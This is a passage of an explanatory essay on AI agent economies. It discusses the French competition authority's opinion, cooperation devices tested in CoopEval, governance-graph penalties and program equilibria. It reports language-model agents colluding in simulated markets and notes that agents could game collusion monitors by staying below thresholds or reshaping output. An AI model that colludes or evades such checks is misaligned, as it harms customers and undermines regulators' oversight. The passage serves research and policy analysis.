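When the authority published its opinion, agents in France could recommend products but not yet complete purchases. Less than 5% of online shops' traffic came from agents, a share the authority thinks could reach 20–25% by 2030. In its press summary, *AI agents*, the authority warns that a company whose agent chooses what people see could favour its own services or those of advertisers. Shops would also lose data on how customers browse, and so become more dependent on the agent's supplier. Companies and other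 bodies that the authority consulted warned of a risk of collusion, which could grow if agents start to negotiate prices.

The authority also tested how ChatGPT and Gemini answer shopping questions, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. It sent them 350 questions about what to buy and 200 about completing a purchase. On the first set, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of its answers but cited it in only 1.0%. Its citations would therefore give a shopper a poor idea of where the advice came from. The authority says the results are not statistically significant, and they cover only two assistants in May 2026.

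The opinion is advisory and does not accuse any company of breaking the law. Its six recommendations are broadly as follows.

- Enforce existing laws fully, try guidelines before new legislation, and make any new rules at EU level.
- Watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent developers, users' freedom to choose an agent, and the ways agents rank products.
- Ensure that developers get fair access to the online marketplaces that distribute AI models.
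- Help users compare agents and make informed choices.
- Make agents work with other companies' services, and let users move their data to another agent.
- Develop shopping standards openly, so that no dominant company controls them.

Letting users move their data would do the most to make switching assistants practical. But it could also strengthen the pressure that worries Critch. If one assistant asks its user to confirm important decisions and another acts at once, easy switching helps the faster one win customers. When users copy whoever earns more, as in the simulations of shared resources, switching can spread selfish agents as well as better ones. Easier switching gives users more power over suppliers, but it doesn't ensure that users choose agents that are good for everyone else.

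### Several rulers and nobody to settle disputes

Large suppliers also set rules for their own agents. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a single sovereign to keep order. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks a society of agents is more likely to have several rulers. A few platforms would each govern their own agents tightly, and nobody would have the power to settle disputes between them.

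Each user may approve what their own agent agrees to, but nobody approves the standard terms and prices that emerge from thousands of such agreements. Suppose most shops' agents start asking for a non-refundable deposit. An assistant that refuses to pay one finds few sellers, so its user ends up accepting deposits. The user can complain to a shop about a particular purchase, but no shop or platform decided that deposits would become normal.

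Baronchelli proposes giving different powers to different institutions, as markets do, rather than looking for one ruler. This arrangement should be judged by whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

Platforms must still obey public authorities. In January 2026 Meta shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp's service for businesses, and in June the European Commission ordered it to restore their access while an investigation continues. The Commission could identify one company and one decision, yet the order still took about five months, by which time many users could have settled on another assistant. Baronchelli's concern is more serious when the harm comes from many agents on several platforms and no single company's conduct explains it.

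### Who gets a capable agent

If people need agents to deal with other agents, those with worse agents or none may fall behind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that an unplanned market of agents could worsen inequality. The clearest experimental evidence comes from Project Deal, where people with a stronger model got better prices. Differences in agent quality matter most when two agents bargain over the same money. If a better agent only helps its user plan a holiday, other people need not lose anything.

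Cost could keep the gap open. The French authority cites an estimate that a complex task for an agent costs about $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with four cents for a single chatbot answer in 2023. At that rate, ten complex tasks a day would cost about $360 a month. Many people couldn't afford this, although the cost of a given task may fall quickly as models improve.

Governments and developers can also restrict access. Anthropic at first offered its most capable models, which could find and exploit software flaws, to a limited group of organisations. In June 2026 the United States government ordered it to cut off access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for non-Americans, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Limiting these models had security reasons, but a foreign business that relied on them would have had to find another supplier at once.

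People who prefer to write for themselves may face a different disadvantage. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, described by either a person or a language model. The models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If an employer's agent did the same, a good applicant who writes her own letter could lose to one who uses an assistant. The experiment did not test hiring, so the size of any effect on job applicants is uncertain.

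### When both sides automate

Hiring also shows how automation on one side can lead to automation on the other. Shahidi and colleagues expect assistants to increase the number of applications and make screening more expensive for employers. Suppose 1,000 people each send ten applications, spread across 100 firms. Each firm receives 100 on average, and a recruiter who spends six minutes on each needs ten hours to read them.

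Now suppose assistants send an application from every person to every firm. Each firm receives 1,000, which would take 100 hours to read. If the recruiter still has only ten hours and picks applications at random, she reads one in ten. The average applicant still has ten applications read, so sending more has not helped. But somebody who still sends only ten by hand can now expect recruiters to read just one. Employers also lose information, because an application no longer shows that the person particularly wants the job.

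The firm could use an agent to screen all 1,000. This could be an improvement, since a good agent might find a suitable person who would never have applied by hand. But if applicants' assistants learn what the agent rewards, letters will become more alike and less informative. The firm will then need other evidence, such as a work sample or an interview. Both sides may spend more than before to fill the same jobs.

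Such races do more damage when an institution has to answer everyone. A tribunal can't ignore valid appeals the way a recruiter can leave applications unread. Suppose a tribunal can decide 100 appeals a week and receives 90. If assistants make appealing so easy that 150 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a week. After a year, 2,600 appeals are undecided and a new one has to wait about six months. The extra appeals aren't necessarily abuse, since some may come from people with good cases who previously found the forms too difficult.

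The tribunal could hire more judges or use software to reject weak appeals. Software that removed 60 appeals a week would stop the backlog from growing. But if 90 well-founded appeals arrived each week and the software wrongly rejected one in 20 of them, about 230 people a year would lose a hearing they should have had. Assistants might then learn to write appeals that pass the filter, and the tribunal would have to tighten the filter or let software decide more cases. Judges could end up deciding only a small share of appeals, even if nobody meant to replace them.

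## Rules and institutions that make cooperation hold

Each board in Critch's production web might consult its directors more often if it could count on its rivals to do the same. Agents that share a lake or a booking system face the same problem. Reputation, contracts, mediators, penalties and conditional commitment can each solve it by making cooperation serve each agent's own interests, so they work even on selfish agents.

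The prisoner's dilemma is a convenient game for comparing these rules and institutions. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used in CoopEval, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns an extra point whatever the other agent does, so two selfish agents end up with 1 each.

### Reputation

When agents have reputations, one that defects now earns less later. If every agent can see its next partner's record and refuses to cooperate with known defectors, an agent that defects once gains 1 point, then gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. In CoopEval, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which means four more on average. An agent that defects therefore gains 1 point and later loses about 4.

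The models nearly always defected against a partner that had just defected, as the theory requires. Contrary to the theory, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent with a good record could have done better by starting again under a new name.

Records are also hard to interpret. The system relies on agents to punish cheats by refusing to cooperate with them, but each refusal then appears as a defection on the punisher's own record. To understand why an agent defected, a partner also needs to see the cheat's record. CoopEval provided this in one version, and the models cooperated less than when they saw only their partner's record.

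An owner who can freely open new accounts can use them to escape a bad record. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes digital credentials, such as a marketplace's signed statement that a seller's agent has completed its sales. A buyer's agent can check the signature but still has to trust the marketplace. Because the seller holds the credentials, it can show the good ones and withhold the rest, so buyers would also need a public list of agents whose credentials had been revoked.

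### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose two agents agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator 2 points. A lone defector then ends up with 1 point and its partner with 2, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both agents have to accept the terms first, and somebody must be able to see what each agent did and collect the payment. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

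A mediator is an outside party that agents can ask to act for them. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the one that delegates if the other does not. Two agents that delegate get 2 points each, while an agent that defects against a delegating partner gets 1, because the mediator defects too. Delegating is never worse than defecting, because the mediator defects for an agent whose partner does not delegate. Agents can decline to use a mediator, unlike a coordinator, which decides for everyone. The arrangement fails if too few agents join, or if the mediator departs from its plan to favour someone.

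In CoopEval, each agent drafted a contract or mediator, the group voted on the drafts, and each agent then chose whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. The table shows the average score, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates.

| Device | Equal mix of six models | After users switch to models that earn more |
|---|---|---|
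| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every device in the table can sustain full cooperation if reputation comes with the fuller records and play is likely enough to continue. The theory also allows everyone to reject the contract and defect, so it could not have predicted the large differences. Contracts probably did well because a group needs only one good draft. In the three-player public goods game, 94% of the drafts made cooperating at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did. Once such a contract is in force, the choice is easy even for a weak model. Mediators required more judgement, and GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate, scored only 24% with them.

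Agents can all keep a contract that is a bad deal for one of them. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114% on the same scale, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. Claude was sometimes too generous, according to Tewolde and colleagues, although its score varied a lot. A user whose agent signed such contracts might never notice that it was giving value to others, because everyone would be keeping their word.

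### Penalties and the governance graph

Contracts bind only those who accept them, whereas a regulator or platform can penalise agents that have not agreed to its rules. A penalty deters if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it is at least the gain from breaking the rule. If breaking a rule gains a firm $300 and the monitor catches one case in four, the penalty must be at least $1,200.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a simulated market with two firms and two products. In each round, both firms' agents decided how much of each product to make, and each product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The firms could divide the market without communicating, by each giving up one product and leaving the other firm a near-monopoly on it.

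The researchers regulated the market with a governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm starts as active, can be warned, fined and suspended, and can return to active. After each round, software checked public figures for warning signs, such as both firms changing output together or each specialising in one product. A second program could apply only the moves in the file and recorded each one in a permanent log. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of better behaviour earned a credit that could reduce a fine. The software never changed a firm's production decisions, except to stop a suspended firm from producing anything.

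For comparison, the researchers ran one version of the market with no rules and another with a written ban on collusion in each agent's prompt. Each version had 90 runs, covering three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

| Version | Average collusion score (0–4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.8 | 5.6% |

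The graph lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban had mixed effects, and for two GPT-5 Mini agents the score rose from 2.9 to 3.6.

The result is less clear than it looks in the table, because the collusion score measures specialisation and market concentration, which are also among the signs that triggered penalties. Firms received notices to diversify across the two products, so an agent could improve its score by splitting its output more evenly while still keeping the total low and prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that was fines, so the fall doesn't show how much buyers gained. Some of the improvement may also have come from feedback rather than fines, because the notices gave each firm its current status every round, whereas the written ban never changed.

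Deterrence was also far from complete. The software acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and want tests with more than two firms.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional commitment can work without a court, a mediator or a regulator. Suppose each owner submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains his idea with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

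If both owners submit CliqueBot, the programs match and cooperate, and each owner gets 2 points. If one owner instead submits a program that always defects, CliqueBot finds no match and defects too, so that owner gets only 1 point. With a program that always cooperates, that owner would get 0. Neither owner can gain by switching alone, so both submitting CliqueBot is a Nash equilibrium. In the ordinary game, a player can switch to defecting without changing the other player's move, but here switching programs also changes the other program's move.

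*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents that cooperate only if their code matches exactly would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Assistants from different companies would never match exactly, so they would not cooperate under this rule.

A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two of these programs will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Other programs cannot exploit them, because a valid proof guarantees that the other side will cooperate.

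### Why language models don't fit the theory

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as a set of rules, and companies often keep these numbers secret. Models also usually answer with some randomness. Even a readable program reassures the other side only if they know it is the one that will run. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) suggests that the theory of program equilibria might also cover prompts, with the model acting as the interpreter. But a model can misread its prompt, and the same prompt can produce different behaviour after a model update.

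A language model could instead write a short conventional program, show it to the other side and let the program decide. This works only if agents can understand one another's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% of its answers correct when the programs' names gave no clues and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder for the models to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but the test was easier than a real negotiation, where the partner may have designed its code to mislead.

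Agents may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). In one version, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that they would cooperate with the opponent if they knew its identity. Every simulated population ended up defecting at an information level of 0.47 and cooperating fully at 0.48. When programs needed to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs, but they suggest that slightly more openness can sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

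Information about an agent supports cooperation only if it reveals how the agent will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which players can't read each other's programs. A developer that can change an assistant's model overnight without changing the assistant's public description is close to that position.

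### Separate economies for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper from Google DeepMind, is about how to design a whole market for agents. It classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged as people adopted agents, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. Today's assistants are creating an economy that nobody designed. It is also wide open, since Muse and Dots buy from ordinary shops with ordinary money. According to the paper, this will probably continue unless many parties act together, because no single company or government controls how open the economy is.

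The alternative is to design an economy for agents that is partly sealed off from the human one. Agents might trade in their own currency, with limits and human checks on exchanging it for pounds or dollars. If their market crashed as American shares did in 2010, less of the damage would spread to the human economy.

The paper accepts that a completely sealed economy would be useless. A restaurant, for example, couldn't pay its cook in agent tokens. If the authorities let people exchange at most £1 million a day, a crash could drain no more than that from the outside economy each day, but if honest users wanted to exchange £3 million to pay for bookings, most would have to wait. Whoever ran the exchange would also have a lot of power. Limits on money don't contain every kind of harm, either. If a hospital let agents allocate its operating theatres in such a market, a breakdown would delay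 operations even if no money crossed the boundary.

These drawbacks matter least in a trial, and the paper recommends supervised pilots, such as managing the energy grid on a university campus or sharing water among farms. It also suggests "mission economies", in which agents earn rewards for advancing a public goal. It reports criticisms of such missions, including that they oversimplify problems and favour chosen winners.

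### Equal budgets and proof of identity

A designed economy could also be fairer. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the paper suggests giving every user the same number of tokens and letting their agents bid for scarce resources. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover tokens to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 tokens and want the same seaside room. Ana would give up to 70 tokens for it and Ben up to 40. If the winner pays the other's bid, Ana gets the room and keeps 60 tokens, while Ben keeps 100. He doesn't envy her, because the room is worth no more to him than the 40 tokens she paid. The same system would discourage assistants from holding spare restaurant reservations, since each reservation would use up tokens the user could spend on something else.

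Equal token budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding, and people without an agent would need some other way to take part. The system also stays fair only if people can't buy tokens with cash, since that would make the budgets unequal.

Fake users are another threat, because someone with ten accounts would get 1,000 tokens. The paper suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human being, either through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Some people will refuse an iris scan, and vouching could exclude people with few contacts.

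Agents would also need identities, and the paper proposes identifiers that agents can carry between platforms, along with disposable ones for short tasks. Disposable identifiers would undermine reputation unless they could be traced to a lasting owner. To limit what agents reveal, the paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent show it can afford a room without disclosing its whole budget.

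### Whom a person can hold responsible

In the restaurant example, twelve people can't get a table because eight assistants hold spare ones. Each assistant did what its user wanted, and none took enough tables to cause the shortage alone, so a diner who wanted to complain would struggle to name anyone at fault.

*Virtual Agent Economies* lists possible causes of harm, including faults in the model or its surrounding software, bad data, malicious users, hackers, failed safeguards and interactions between agents. Dividing legal responsibility among an agent's developer, the business that deploys it and its user is already difficult. It is hardest when the harm comes from interactions between agents, because every product may have worked as intended. Competition law is unlikely to help the diners, because the eight assistants did not coordinate.

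The paper proposes treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable body, much as the law treats a company. That makes sense for a team that one business runs, but works less well for strangers' assistants, which have no common assets to pay compensation from and no directors to answer questions. For the diners, making the booking platform responsible would be more practical, since it can see every reservation and limit how many each person holds. If the harm arose across several platforms, there might be no one party able to do this.

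The paper proposes three levels of oversight. Software would watch transactions and flag suspicious ones, a second automated system would freeze payments or accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would handle only the most difficult or serious cases. Permanent records of what each agent did would help the experts trace the cause of a problem. People also need a way to challenge decisions that software makes about them.

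The number of cases could easily overwhelm the expert reviewers. Suppose agents make 10 million transactions a day and the software freezes one in 1,000, or 10,000 a day. If 200 reviewers each decide 20 cases a day, they can handle 4,000, and people affected by the other 6,000 freezes can appeal only to software. Freezes could expire after a day unless a person confirmed them, which would protect honest users but also release some fraudulent payments. The paper's proposals are not law, and they leave open who would pay the reviewers.

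### When the cooperating agents are a cartel

The main objection to all these devices is that they can also help agents collude. If two shops both charge £30 for a kettle when competition could bring the price down to £20, they are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma sense, and a shop that undercuts the other is defecting. A contract could fine whichever shop cut its price, a mediator could set both prices, or each shop could publish a program that charges £30 as long as its rival's program does. The table of points would be much the same as before because it leaves out the customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn of this risk. Duclaux and colleagues chose their experiment partly as a model of collusion, so the openness that helped their programs cooperate would also help a cartel.

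Some designs separate useful cooperation from collusion. Contracts and mediators, which worked best in CoopEval, usually need somebody to operate them, and a platform can refuse to enforce a price agreement between competitors, as courts do. But agents that meet repeatedly can cooperate without them, so refusing to enforce agreements would not stop patient sellers who can see one another's prices from colluding.

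Platforms can also control what agents learn about each other. A reputation system could show whether a seller delivers on time without revealing its past prices to rivals. Auditors, but not competitors, could inspect a seller's pricing program. Sellers could make private offers to buyers' agents, which would let a seller undercut a cartel without its rivals knowing. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were closer to the competitive level when one seller had less data than the other. But secret prices would make it harder for people without an agent to compare sellers.

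Another option is to give the people who would bear the cost a say. In CoopEval, only the players voted on contracts. If an agent representing customers could veto contracts, it would reject the shops' agreement to charge £30. None of these experiments tested this, and customers' interests are not always so simple.

Fishing boats that agree to catch less may save the stock, but they also raise the price of fish. The written ban in *Institutional AI* prohibited firms from limiting production to raise prices, and software that tracked only catches and prices could misclassify a conservation agreement as a cartel. To distinguish the two, the software would also need data on how many fish are left, and somebody would have to decide how much more people should pay for fish now so that there are still some to catch later.
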